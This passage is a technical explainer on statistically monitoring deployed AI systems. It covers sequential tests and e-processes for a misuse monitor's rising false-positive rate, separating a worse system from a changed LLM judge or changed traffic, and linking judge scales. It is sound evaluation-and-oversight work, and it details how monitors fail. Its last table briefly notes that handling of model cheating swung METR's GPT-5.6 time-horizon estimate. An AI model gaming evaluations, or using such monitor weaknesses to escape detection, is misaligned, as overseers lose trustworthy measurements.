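An e-process also needs a reliable baseline. If the old labels are consistent with a starting rate as high as 3%, a cautious operator would test against 3% instead of 2%. Detecting a rate of 4% would then take about 1,900 messages, five times as many as with the 2% baseline.

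The gambler also has to decide how large a change to bet on. If the rate has risen only to 3%, a bet on 4% typically takes about 3,800 messages to reach 20, while a bet on 3% takes about 1,350. If the gambler splits the initial stake equally between the two bets, their combined value typically reaches 20 within about 1,670 messages if the rate is 3% and 470 if it is 4%. The average of several valid bets is also valid, and Shin and colleagues use such mixtures to detect changes of unknown size.

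### Testing whether the average error has risen too far

With enough labels, a bet on a small change will detect a rise from 2% to 2.1%, which hardly any operator would act on. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether performance has got worse by more than a stated tolerance. They choose a loss between 0 and 1 for each case, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and call its expected value the risk. They monitor the running risk, which is the average risk over all cases since deployment.

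The test compares two bounds. A labelled sample from before deployment gives an upper bound U on the starting risk. Labels collected in deployment give a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk, which the test updates with each new case or batch. The test raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U + tolerance

The lower bound Lₜ must hold at all times simultaneously, and the methods for constructing it are closely related to the betting argument. If U has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, and Lₜ has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas give one such lower bound that stays valid when the traffic keeps drifting, provided the cases are independent.

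With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the test was applied to a network that reads handwritten digits. It consistently raised an alarm for only one distortion, shifting the digits within the image, which looks like the mildest of those tried. On a set of photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. How much inputs appear to change is therefore a poor guide to how much performance suffers.

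Uncertainty in the baseline can make the test miss a change the operator cares about. Suppose the monitor in the running example wrongly flagged 20 of 1,000 harmless messages before deployment. The upper bound on its false positive rate is then about 3.1%. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, the lower bound on the current rate has to exceed 4.1% to trigger an alarm, so a rate that doubles to 4% will almost never trigger one, however many new labels the operator collects. Only a larger baseline sample or a smaller tolerance can fix this.

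#### Adding a model's labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of human labels this test needs. A model labels additional cases, and the PPI++ formula combines its labels with the human ones to estimate the risk at each step. Zhang and colleagues choose the formula's weight λ, which sets how much the estimate relies on the model, from earlier data only. The lower bound on the running risk is then

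Lₜ = average of the estimates so far − u(Vₜ) / t

where Vₜ adds up the squared differences between each estimate and the average of the earlier ones. The function u increases with Vₜ, so steadier estimates give a narrower margin and an earlier alarm. The method also uses a prediction-powered upper bound for the starting risk.

As in the original test, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the two bounds. As with other prediction-powered estimates, this limit holds however bad the model's labels are, provided the human-labelled sample at each step is random, though bad labels delay detection.

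In their language-model experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, as it answered questions from several public benchmarks. Each step supplied one human-labelled and 15 unlabelled cases. From step 200 they introduced questions that a larger Qwen model had answered wrongly. The true running risk passed the allowed level at step 280. The prediction-powered test raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for the test that used human labels alone.

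The gain depended on which model supplied the extra labels. With λ chosen from earlier data, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. With λ fixed at 1, the weakest model made the alarm only about two steps earlier. Even GPT-4.1 reduced the delay after step 280 by only about a third, from 250 steps to 170. Zhang and colleagues' default settings allow a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Few operators would accept that, and lowering it would delay the alarms.

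A test with no human labels may fail to raise an alarm. In Zhang and colleagues' image experiment, the risk passed the allowed level at step 600. The prediction-powered test raised an alarm at about step 760, and the test with human labels did so at about step 800. An existing method that used only unlabelled images raised no alarm during the experiment.

### When the change comes late

A running average responds slowly to a change that follows a long good period, because the earlier results dilute the new ones. Suppose the monitor's false positive rate stays at 2% for 200 days and then doubles. The running average passes 3% only after another 200 days, even if the operator knows every day's rate exactly. The same dilution explains why the risk in Zhang and colleagues' experiment passed the limit 80 steps after the harder questions began.

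A single bet is also slower to detect a change that comes late. After 1,000 harmless messages at a rate of 2%, the gambler's wealth has typically fallen to about 0.002. If the rate then doubles, the gambler has to win back these losses before reaching 20, which takes about 1,180 messages instead of 380.

Restarting the test solves this. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm as soon as any of them does. Shin and colleagues generalise the idea in what they call e-detectors, which combine bets started at every step. Nobody has to track thousands of separate bets, because simple formulas update the combined wealth W after each message:

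W = multiplier × max(W, 1), for the largest of the bets

W = multiplier × (W + 1), for the sum of the bets

The maximum works like a cumulative-sum chart, since past losses cannot take the stake below 1. The sum is known as the Shiryaev-Roberts rule.

A test that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm, so the guarantee covers only the average run length, which is the average number of messages before a false alarm. With an alarm at W = 1/α, that average is at least 1/α. At 50 labels a day, a threshold of 20 would guarantee an average of only 20 messages, less than a day's labels. To guarantee an average of 1,000 days, the threshold has to be 50,000.

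Approximate delays for a false positive rate that doubles from 2% to 4%, at 50 labels a day, are:

| Rule | False alarms if nothing changes | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative-sum chart, threshold 6.5 | One per 1,000 days, if the calibration is right | 12 days |
| Single bet, change on the first day | At most a 5% chance, ever | 8 days |
| Single bet, change after 20 days | At most a 5% chance, ever | 24 days |
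| Largest of the restarted bets | At most one per 1,000 days | 25 days |
| Sum of the restarted bets | At most one per 1,000 days | 15 days |

The sum of the restarted bets looks like the best default for this operator. It is only about three days slower than a well-calibrated chart, and its threshold does not depend on simulating past data. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum over the maximum when both use this threshold, because the sum always raises the alarm at least as early.

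The operator can restart and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm by giving each new bet a smaller stake, so that the stakes never total more than 1. The delay in detecting a change then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. The operator can instead average only recent weeks, but the best window length depends on the size of the change, which nobody knows in advance.

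*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another method for detecting a sudden rise in a model's average loss. Its expected delay is shorter for larger rises, so the most harmful changes are the quickest to detect.

### Changes in the inputs

An operator may prefer to test whether the inputs have changed, for example whether messages have become longer. This needs no labels and can use all 100,000 messages a day. But with so much data, the test detects changes that hardly matter. For example, if the share of long messages rises from 5.0% to 5.3%, comparing a day before the rise with a day after it gives a p-value of about 0.002. Yet with the earlier false positive rates of 2% for short messages and 12% for long ones, the overall false positive rate rises only from 2.50% to 2.53%.

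Even a large change in the inputs can be harmless. In an example from Podkopaev and Ramdas, one of two classes falls from 70% of cases to 30%, but a classifier that separates the classes well stays accurate. An input test also misses concept shift, such as a new ban on requests that users were already sending. The test is therefore more useful for deciding when to label more messages than as evidence that the monitor has got worse.

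#### Tests that adjust for a new mix of inputs

A conformal test martingale ranks the size of the model's error on each new labelled case among its errors on earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. If large errors become more common, a gambler who bets on high ranks makes money, and Ville's inequality limits false alarms as before. But an ordinary test of this kind can also react to a harmless change in the inputs, because that too can make some ranks more common.

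*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for changes in the mix of inputs by weighting the earlier cases. If long messages rise from 1% of traffic to 10%, each earlier long message counts 10 times as much in the ranking. In practice, a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones estimates the weights. A second test, which uses only the inputs, determines when the adjustment should begin.

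Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of patients in medical spending data without making the model's predictions less reliable. The ordinary test raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. On photographs with altered brightness, the weighted test raised no alarm for mild and moderate changes but did at the most severe level, where it could no longer adjust.

The weighted test also detected harmful changes quickly. When the relation between inputs and labels changed in three tabular data sets, it raised an alarm after 116 to 190 cases on average. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test took 537 to 803 with the same 1% limit on false alarms. The weighted test's advantage was smaller when both methods used restarts, and it disappeared on one data set.

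In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, ordinary conformal tests consistently detected only sharp drifts, and responded similarly to slow drifts whether or not they were harmful. The tests also did badly when the shift came at the start or after only 100 normal cases. Prinster and colleagues had much larger samples from before the change, which probably explains part of why their results were more favourable. With too few normal cases, or a slow enough drift, the test can come to treat the new conditions as normal.

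Earlier versions of the paper on the weighted test left out an assumption that the general theorem requires. The current version corrects this and includes a counterexample. According to Prinster and colleagues, the assumption holds in the setting they tested, so their experimental results are unaffected.

For a monitor, the adjustment can hide a real problem. If longer messages double the false positive rate, but the monitor is no worse than before at any given length, a weighted test with good weights should raise no alarm, even though reviewers now have twice as many false flags to read. This is because the test detects changes in how the monitor handles a given kind of message. The operator also needs an unadjusted test of the error rate to find out whether the total number of errors has become unacceptable.

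### Setting the tolerance and the false-alarm budget

The operator should set the tolerance based on the consequences of errors, before looking at new data. Suppose the review team in the running example can read 4,000 flagged messages a day. If 900 of those are bad, the team can read up to 3,100 false flags from the 99,000 harmless messages, which is a false positive rate of 3.1%. The tolerance is therefore 1.1 percentage points above the starting rate of 2%.

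A tolerance from a published experiment may make no sense elsewhere. Podkopaev and Ramdas treat a 5-point drop in accuracy as significant in several tests. For this monitor, a 5-point tolerance would allow a false positive rate of 7%, at which the team would have to read more than 7,800 messages a day. Their method can also use a relative tolerance, such as a 50% increase, or a fixed limit, such as a minimum accuracy of 80%.

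The false-alarm budget depends on how many investigations the team can carry out, and it has to cover all the checks together. Ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. To keep the total at 5%, the operator can allow each check 0.5%, which means raising an alarm at a wealth of 200 instead of 20. Because wealth grows exponentially, this tenfold increase in the threshold only raises the number of labels needed to detect a doubled false positive rate from about 380 to about 670.

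The budget can be divided unequally. An operator most worried about one language could allow 3% for that check and share the remaining 2% among the others. The operator has to fix both the division and the list of groups in advance, because choosing whichever group looks worst after seeing the results brings back the repeated-testing problem.

Live labels, like reference items, need a separate check for each kind of traffic. Suppose the traffic consists of five equally common types of message, and the false positive rate doubles from 2% to 4% for only one of them. The overall rate then rises to just 2.4%. A bet on an overall rate of 4% typically loses money when the true rate is 2.4%, so it will probably never raise an alarm. A bet on exactly 2.4% would need about 7,800 labels to raise one, or 156 days at 50 labels a day.

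If the operator instead divides the 50 daily labels and the 5% budget equally among the five types, each check gets 10 labels a day and raises an alarm at a wealth of 100. The check on the affected type needs about 580 labels, or 58 days. A change that affects all five types would take longer to detect this way than with an overall check, so it is worth keeping part of the 5% budget for an overall check, which can use the same labels.

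## Telling a worse system from a changed judge or changed traffic

When live scores fall far enough to raise an alarm, the system may have got worse, the judge may have become stricter, or users may have started sending harder tasks. An operator who guesses wrong could roll back a healthy system or leave a faulty one running. The operator can find the cause by varying the judge, the system and the tasks separately, but only if they kept earlier outputs.

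### Scoring old and new outputs with both judges

Suppose a chatbot's average score on 500 test questions was 0.82 in March and 0.76 in April, and both the chatbot and the judge changed versions in between. The operator still has the March answers. In a crossed replay, both judges score both sets of answers:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old outputs | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| New outputs | 0.81 | 0.76 |

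The new judge lowers the score by 0.05 when the answers stay the same (along each row), and the new chatbot lowers it by 0.01 when the judge stays the same (down each column). The judge therefore accounts for 0.05 of the reported fall of 0.06, and the chatbot for 0.01. Routine scoring had already produced the 0.82 and the 0.76, so the replay takes only 1,000 extra judge calls.

The chatbot's effect of 0.01 may be due to chance. Two judges usually give the same answer similar scores, so suppose the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 0.13. Scores for two chatbots' answers to the same question differ more, so suppose those differences have a standard deviation of 0.30. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 0.006 for the judge's effect and 0.013 for the chatbot's, which is larger than the chatbot's effect itself.

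The rows can also show different effects. If the old judge had given the new answers 0.79 instead of 0.81, changing the judge would lower the old answers' score by 0.05 but the new answers' score by only 0.03. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides a change in performance among several simultaneous causes with Shapley values, which average each cause's effect over every order in which the changes could have happened. Here, this method attributes 0.04 of the drop to the judge and 0.02 to the chatbot. The operator should still report the difference between the rows, because it means the effect of changing the judge depends on which answers are graded.

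Crossed replay also works for changes in grading rules. A release of τ²-bench changed the pass criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks without warning that old and new scores were not comparable. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved attempts, 77 results changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Individual models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, which reversed the ranking of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

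If the tasks have changed, the old model has to attempt the new version. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) did this for a test of workplace agents after correcting faults in it. GPT-4 scored 49% on the original version and 57% on the corrected one, so comparing a newer model's score on the corrected test with GPT-4's original score could overstate the improvement by 8 points.

### When the provider has retired the old judge

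Without the old judge, the operator in the example cannot obtain the 0.81. But the operator still has the saved score of 0.82 and can run the new judge on the old answers, which gives 0.77. The operator can therefore still measure the judge's effect on the old answers (0.05) and the chatbot's effect as scored by the new judge (0.01).

*OneDayAgent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview, used as a judge, scored one agent run at 80.39% in March 2026. By July, that judge was no longer available in the evaluation environment, so its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, re-scored the same saved run and gave it 77.27%. The new judge was stricter in several ways, such as checking that files existed instead of relying on the agent's claims. A July run that scored 79% from the new judge would therefore be better than the March run.

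An operator who kept no old outputs can re-score reference items with the new judge, if the old judge's scores for them are on file. This shows how much the two judges' scores differ on those items, which may not resemble the system's own answers. If no old scores exist either, the old and new results are not comparable, and the operator has to start a new baseline. Providers often announce a model's retirement in advance, and the safest use of that time is to have both judges score several weeks of current outputs.

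Adding back the 0.05 converts later scores to the old scale only if the new judge lowers all scores by about the same amount.

### How far a new version moves the scores

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested that assumption on research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. They had successive versions of three open models score the same proposals with the same instructions. They also had each version score the proposals twice to measure how much the selection of the best 30% changes by chance.

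| Judge change | Average shift, in standard deviations | Change in the top 30% | Part beyond repeat runs of one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly chance | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Newer judges were not consistently stricter. Among commercial models, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's pro model was 0.42 more lenient than its flash model on a smaller set of 48 proposals.

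The average can hide more serious changes. Gemma's average barely moved, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. If a system had improved from weak to strong outputs, an offset measured on its old outputs would shift the new scores in the wrong direction. For both Qwen and Gemma, even a straight-line conversion fitted to all the proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual scores changed.

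Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each one. Most of the 59% change in its top 30% would have happened without a new version, because the old version's rankings were already unstable. But a judge that gives nearly everything the same score can no longer detect whether a system is getting worse.

Changing the judge matters much less on some tasks. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), GPT-5.4 and then Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same saved answers from nine models on cybersecurity tests. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score moved by more than 0.22 points. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), however, a grader from another model family ranked the agents identically but scored them about 11.5 points higher. Changing graders would not affect the ranking of agents compared on one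 day, but it would look like a large improvement on a chart over time.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive MiniMax models as judges on four data sets. The judges' accuracy differed by at most 0.022, and none of the nine differences was statistically significant. However, equally accurate judges can make different mistakes, so similar accuracy does not guarantee similar scores for a particular system.

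### Testing the judge against frozen human labels

Crossed replay explains a fall after someone has noticed it. *Who Drifted*, a June 2026 preprint by Yitao Li, proposes a method that looks for the cause during monitoring by running one test on live scores and another on reference items.

For the live test, a cheap judge scores every output and a stronger judge scores a random sample, 30% in the main experiments. A prediction-powered estimate combines the two. Each pairing of a topic with a grading criterion, such as helpfulness in creative writing, has its own e-process, which measures the evidence that the average score has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level. When Li simulated a fall in a single topic, a test that pooled all topics never detected the milder version at any sampling rate tried.

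For the reference test, the strong judge also re-scores a randomly chosen reference item after every fifth live output. The quantity of interest is

gap = judge's score − frozen human label

Before monitoring starts, the judge scores the whole reference set to establish the normal average gap between its scores and human scores. A judge that has always scored 0.03 above people therefore causes no alarm. Further e-processes test whether the gap has risen or fallen, separately for each grading criterion.

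Only a change in the judge can alter the average gap, because the reference answers and their human labels are fixed. The gap doesn't change if the system gets worse or users send harder questions, since the live system's outputs aren't used to calculate it. If the judge doesn't change, the chance that the reference test ever raises an alarm is at most its false-alarm limit, which Li sets at 10%.

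The two tests can raise alarms at different times, so Li adds a guard window of W outputs:

- If neither test raises an alarm, the verdict is that nothing has changed.
- If the reference test raises an alarm before the live test, or no more than W outputs after it, the verdict is "judge". This also applies if only the reference test raises an alarm.
- If the live test raises an alarm and the reference test does not follow within W outputs, the verdict is "system".

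The window is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers live scores. If the live test reacts first and the reference test is too slow, the verdict is wrong. When the judge has changed, the chance of this error is

P(time of live alarm + W < time of reference alarm)

Re-scoring reference items more often triggers the reference alarm sooner. A wider window gives that alarm more time to fire but delays a "system" verdict. Sampling more live outputs detects real faults sooner, but it also makes the live test react faster to a stricter judge, so an operator who raises the sampling rate may have to re-score reference items more often.

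### Li's experiments

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of AI answers that people rated on five criteria, and TL;DR, a set of rated summaries of Reddit posts. For each condition, Li simulated 60 random streams of 1,200 items each, with any change introduced at item 300. The strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Li used 200 reference items unless the table lists a different number.

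| Condition and result | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version, detected as a judge change | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter judge prompt, attributed to the judge (W = 300) | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Artificially strict judge, only 50 reference items re-scored rarely, attributed to the system | 48 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Worse system only, attributed to the system | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
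| No change, attributed to the judge | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| No change, false alarm from a rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

The new version, a smaller model called Gemini 3.5 Flash, moved average scores by −0.01 to +0.07, depending on the criterion. Detecting this small shift took about 500 items after the change on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR. Two of the 60 detections on HelpSteer2 were probably false alarms from before the change, because a separate comparison in the preprint gives 97%. With only 50 reference items and a re-score after every 20th output, the method detected the change in 4 of 60 streams on each data set.

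The method never attributed the score changes caused by the new version to the system. This is limited evidence in the method's favor, because the live test detects only falls in scores and the new version mostly raised them, making a "system" verdict very unlikely.

The stricter prompt is a better test because it lowered nearly all scores, by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR. On HelpSteer2, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of 120 streams with a window of 50 items, and in 10 with a window of 300. On TL;DR the larger shift set off the reference alarm sooner, and the longer window removed all the errors. (The preprint's abstract gives 240 of 240, but the detailed results contain 120 streams.)

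In half of these 120 streams, Li had also made the system worse but still counted "judge" as the right verdict. The method isn't designed to separate simultaneous causes. The rationale is that a changed judge makes the live alarm unreliable, so the operator should check the judge first. After a "judge" verdict, the operator still has to find out whether the system is also worse, for example with a crossed replay.

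In the third row of the table, the reference test was too slow. The artificial change lowered scores by 0.25, and the window was 50 items. When the test re-scored one of 50 reference items after every 20th output, it detected the change after about 420 to 440 items, by which time the live test had usually raised its alarm. With 200 reference items and a re-score after every fifth output, it detected the change after 120 to 140 items, and the number of judge changes wrongly attributed to the system fell from 48 to 0 on HelpSteer2 and from 58 to 5 on TL;DR.

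The rolling z-test compares the average gap over recent reference items with its normal value. It uses a 5% significance level at every new reading, so its false alarms accumulate. Li also tried a Page–Hinkley test, a variant of the cumulative-sum chart, with its threshold set on 60 streams without drift. It gave few false alarms (8% and 3%) but detected the new judge version in only 8% of HelpSteer2 streams and 40% of TL;DR streams.

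The main configuration cost about 0.64 times as much as grading every output with the strong judge. On the same scale, the cheap judge accounted for 0.125, the sampled live outputs for 0.30 and the reference items for 0.20. With the 300-item window, the cost on HelpSteer2 rose to between 0.68 and 0.71. A configuration that cost 0.21 missed most real drops in the system's quality.

The preprint has a single author, and Li introduced every change suddenly at a known point. Li also scored each item once per judge and reused the saved scores, so the streams contain none of the variation between repeated judge calls. The reference items came from the same data sets as the live ones, whereas in a deployed system the reference items gradually become less like the traffic. The reference test pools all topics, so a change in the judge that affected only programming questions, for example, would take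 longer to detect.

### When the traffic has changed

A "system" verdict from Li's method means only that the judge has probably not changed, because Li counts harder or different traffic as system drift. In the language-model experiment by Zhang and colleagues, for example, the alarm was correct because the error rate had risen, but the questions had changed, not the model.

Changed traffic can also make an unchanged judge less accurate. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this "judge drift" in *PromptOps*. Frozen reference items don't reveal it, nor do they reveal a monitor's extra false alarms on longer messages. Detecting judge drift requires new human labels on current traffic.

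To tell a worse system from harder traffic, the operator can repeatedly run the current system on a fixed set of tasks. These tasks cannot get harder, so if the judge has not changed, a fall in the score on them points to the system. If that score holds steady while live scores fall, the traffic is the likely cause, though the system could also have developed a fault on a kind of task that the fixed set lacks. If the old version still runs, the operator can test it on a sample of current tasks. If it does as badly as the new version, the tasks have become harder.

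#### Comparing scores within each type of input

When no fixed task set is available, the operator can divide live traffic into types and compare scores within each. Suppose the average has again fallen from 0.82 to 0.76, but the judge is the same:

| | Short questions | Long tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 80% of traffic, score 0.86 | 20% of traffic, score 0.66 | 0.82 |
| April | 60% of traffic, score 0.86 | 40% of traffic, score 0.61 | 0.76 |

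With March's scores and April's mix, the average would have been 0.78. By this calculation, the change in traffic accounts for 0.04 of the fall and lower scores on long tasks for 0.02. But if the operator compares the monthly scores using March's mix, the lower scores account for only 0.01 and the traffic for 0.05. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) notes that economists use the same kind of split, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to explain differences between groups.

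Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing one month over the other. They compare scores on a shared mix that favours inputs common in both periods. If a type makes up a share p of the old traffic and q of the new, its weight is proportional to

p × q / (p + q)

In the example, long tasks make up 28% of the shared mix, so the lower scores account for 0.28 × 0.05 = 0.014 of the fall. The change in traffic accounts for the other 0.046.

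The formula gives no weight to types of input that did not exist before. These types have no earlier score to compare against, so Cai and colleagues attribute any poor performance on them to the traffic. But the system may be bad at these tasks, and an operator who blamed only the traffic would miss a problem worth fixing.

Real inputs rarely fall into two distinct types, so Cai and colleagues estimate the weights with a classifier, as in the weighted test by Prinster and colleagues. This method assumes that inputs the classifier can't distinguish are equally difficult in both periods. If April's long tasks are harder than March's in some way the operator hasn't recorded, the calculation attributes the fall to the system.

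Reweighting old results can be less accurate than assuming no change when the recorded inputs are faulty. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. When they increased the share of less active customers, reweighting estimated the model's F1-score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) with an error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 from assuming no change. They then simulated a data fault that recorded zero activity for half of the customers. Reweighting treated these customers as truly inactive and had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.09 from assuming no change. A logging fault that cut off long messages could distort a comparison by length in the same way.

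### Combining the checks

The checks are most useful together, because each cause produces a different pattern of results:

| Check | Worse system | Stricter judge | More hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current judge re-scores reference items | Same | Falls | Same |
| Current system repeats fixed tasks, scored by the current judge | Falls | Falls | Same |
| Live scores within each type of input | Fall | Fall | Same |
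| Share of each type of input | Same | Same | Changes |

The system and its traffic often change together, since a new version that handles long tasks better may attract more of them. Tasks can also become harder within a type, which lowers live scores for that type but not scores on fixed tasks.

The same comparisons work for the monitor in the running example, whose flagged share rose from 2.88% to 4.86%. The operator runs saved messages through the monitor again and finds that it flags the same ones, so the monitor has not changed. The operator then looks at short and long messages separately. The monitor would still flag 2.88% of short messages if longer messages caused the rise, but 4.86% if misuse had instead risen to 3.25% among messages of ordinary length. These checks need no new labels, but they cannot distinguish a rise in misuse confined to long messages from a higher false positive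 rate on them.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes automating comparisons of live traffic. Its software groups requests by topic, tests whether each topic's share of traffic has changed, and separately tests whether quality has changed within each topic. The paper does not measure how often these tests raise false alarms or miss real changes.

An operator can learn which causes the checks tend to confuse by making a few changes on purpose, so that the true cause is known each time. For systems that choose between several language models, *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) recommends updating one model, changing its quantization or shifting the mix of tasks while keeping everything else in the evaluation fixed.

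## Acting on an alarm and restating earlier results

Once the operator has found the likely cause of an alarm, the right response depends on whether the problem is in the instrument or in what it measures.

| Cause | Response | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Longer or unfamiliar inputs | Reset the threshold on labelled current traffic, or retrain the monitor | Both error rates, for each kind of input |
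| Update to the model that a probe reads | Map the new activations to the old ones, or retrain the probe | False positive rate at the threshold in use |
| New judge version or prompt | Return to the pinned version, or calibrate the new one against human labels | Gap from human labels on reference items |
| Changed machines or serving software | Restore the recorded limits and versions | Reference solutions, and repeat runs of a stored model |
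| Worse system | Leave the instrument alone, and fix or roll back the system | The same fixed tasks |
| More misuse | Leave the instrument alone, and add reviewers or restrict access | New labels on live traffic |

Resetting a threshold is quick, but the monitor then catches fewer bad messages. In the running example, longer messages doubled the monitor's false positive rate to 4%. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold to bring the rate back to 2% lowers the true positive rate from 0.90 to about 0.84. Reviewers then read 1,980 fewer false flags a day, but the monitor misses 164 bad messages instead of 100. Retraining can avoid much of this loss, and it worked for Kramár and colleagues' attention probe on long prompts.

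### Setting readings aside

When a laboratory balance gives the wrong reading for its check weight, the laboratory stops using it and sets aside every result since the balance last passed this check, because the fault could have begun at any time since then. Staff then find the fault, recalibrate the balance and weigh the check weight again before they resume work.

Suppose a monitor passes its weekly reference check on September 1 and fails on September 8. Its readings for the roughly 700,000 messages it scored between the two checks are now provisional. If the operator saved the messages, the repaired monitor can score them again. If not, the dashboard should show that week as unreliable.

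The monitor should keep sending flags to reviewers while the operator investigates, even though its readings have been set aside. A monitor with a doubled false positive rate still catches 90% of bad messages.

The fault may also have begun before the last check that the monitor passed. A check with an 80% chance of detecting a given drift misses it one time in five, but two independent checks would both miss it only 4% of the time, so for important results the operator can go back one check further. Hourly log-probability tracking may show when a hosted judge changed, but it misses small changes, so the earlier readings may be wrong even if it raised no alarm.

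### The risk of recalibrating away a real change

Suppose the flagged share rises from 2.88% to 4.86%, and the operator assumes the monitor has become too sensitive and raises the threshold until the share is back at 2.88%. If misuse had actually risen to 3.25% of traffic, the higher threshold lowers the true positive rate to about 0.76. The dashboard looks normal, but the monitor now misses about 780 bad messages a day, compared with 325 at the old threshold.

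A team can make the same mistake with a judge. If a chatbot's answers get worse and the team rewrites the judge's prompt until the average score recovers, the new prompt hides the decline. Re-scoring reference items would expose this, because the judge would now give the same answers higher scores than before.

Resetting the baseline too often can hide a slow decline. If the tolerance is 0.05 and the team resets the baseline every quarter, a system could lose 0.04 each quarter without an alarm and be 0.16 worse after a year. Operators should also keep comparing against the original baseline.

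Automated laboratories face a similar problem. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, note that a changed signal can come from the specimen, from drift in the apparatus or from a measurement artefact. Their review describes experiments as a cycle of recording, diagnosing, calibrating and confirming. Diagnosing before calibrating is what protects a real change from being corrected away. For an AI instrument, the steps could be:

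1. Save the outputs, raw scores and current configuration before changing anything.
2. Mark all readings since the last valid check as provisional.
3. Re-score the reference items several times and compare the result with the noise floor.
4. Test the system, judge and traffic separately, with new human labels if the inputs have changed.
5. Repair only what the evidence points to. Set thresholds from labelled cases and calibrate judges against human labels, without aiming for the old live reading.
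6. Measure the reference items again, including some that nobody used for the repair.
7. Re-score the saved outputs, restate the affected readings and restart the sequential tests.

If the cause is still unclear after the fourth step, it is safer to treat the deterioration as real. Someone outside the team that built the system should approve any recalibration, since that team benefits if the deterioration is attributed to the judge rather than the system.

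### Linking the old scale to the new one

Sometimes the operator can't restore the old instrument, for example because a provider is retiring the judge. The new judge then starts a new scale. To link the two, both judges score the same n items while both are available:

offset = average of (new score − old score)

standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two scores. In the crossed replay described earlier, the new judge scored the same 500 answers 0.05 lower, and s was 0.13. The standard error is 0.006, so the 95% interval for the offset runs from −0.061 to −0.039. An April score of 0.76 becomes 0.81 on the old scale.

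Every converted score contains the same error from the link. This error cancels when the operator compares April with May, but not April with March. Grading more answers with the new judge cannot reduce the uncertainty of a comparison across the break below ±0.011.

Two judges with an offset of zero can still disagree on many individual answers, so they aren't necessarily interchangeable. Suppose each passes 350 of the same 500 answers, but each passes 60 that the other fails, so they disagree on 120. If the old judge disagrees with itself on only 20 answers when it grades them twice, most of the disagreement comes from the change of judge. A later version of the chatbot could then score higher with the new judge and lower with the old one. The two Gemma versions that Zhang and Yang compared differed in this way.

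In such a case the operator should end the old series and start a new one without converting any scores. The operator should set the limit on disagreement beforehand, for example at twice the disagreement between repeat runs of the old judge. Even when a conversion is acceptable, the operator should mark the break on the chart, show both sets of scores for the overlap, and keep the original values available.

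### METR's time-horizon revisions

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Length means how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the model works on it. The model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

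Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In 2026, the reported horizons changed or became ambiguous for three different reasons:

| Date | What differed | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| January | Tasks and evaluation software | Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes |
| March | Statistical fit | Recent models fell by up to 20% |
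| June | Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol came out at 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |

#### New tasks and new software

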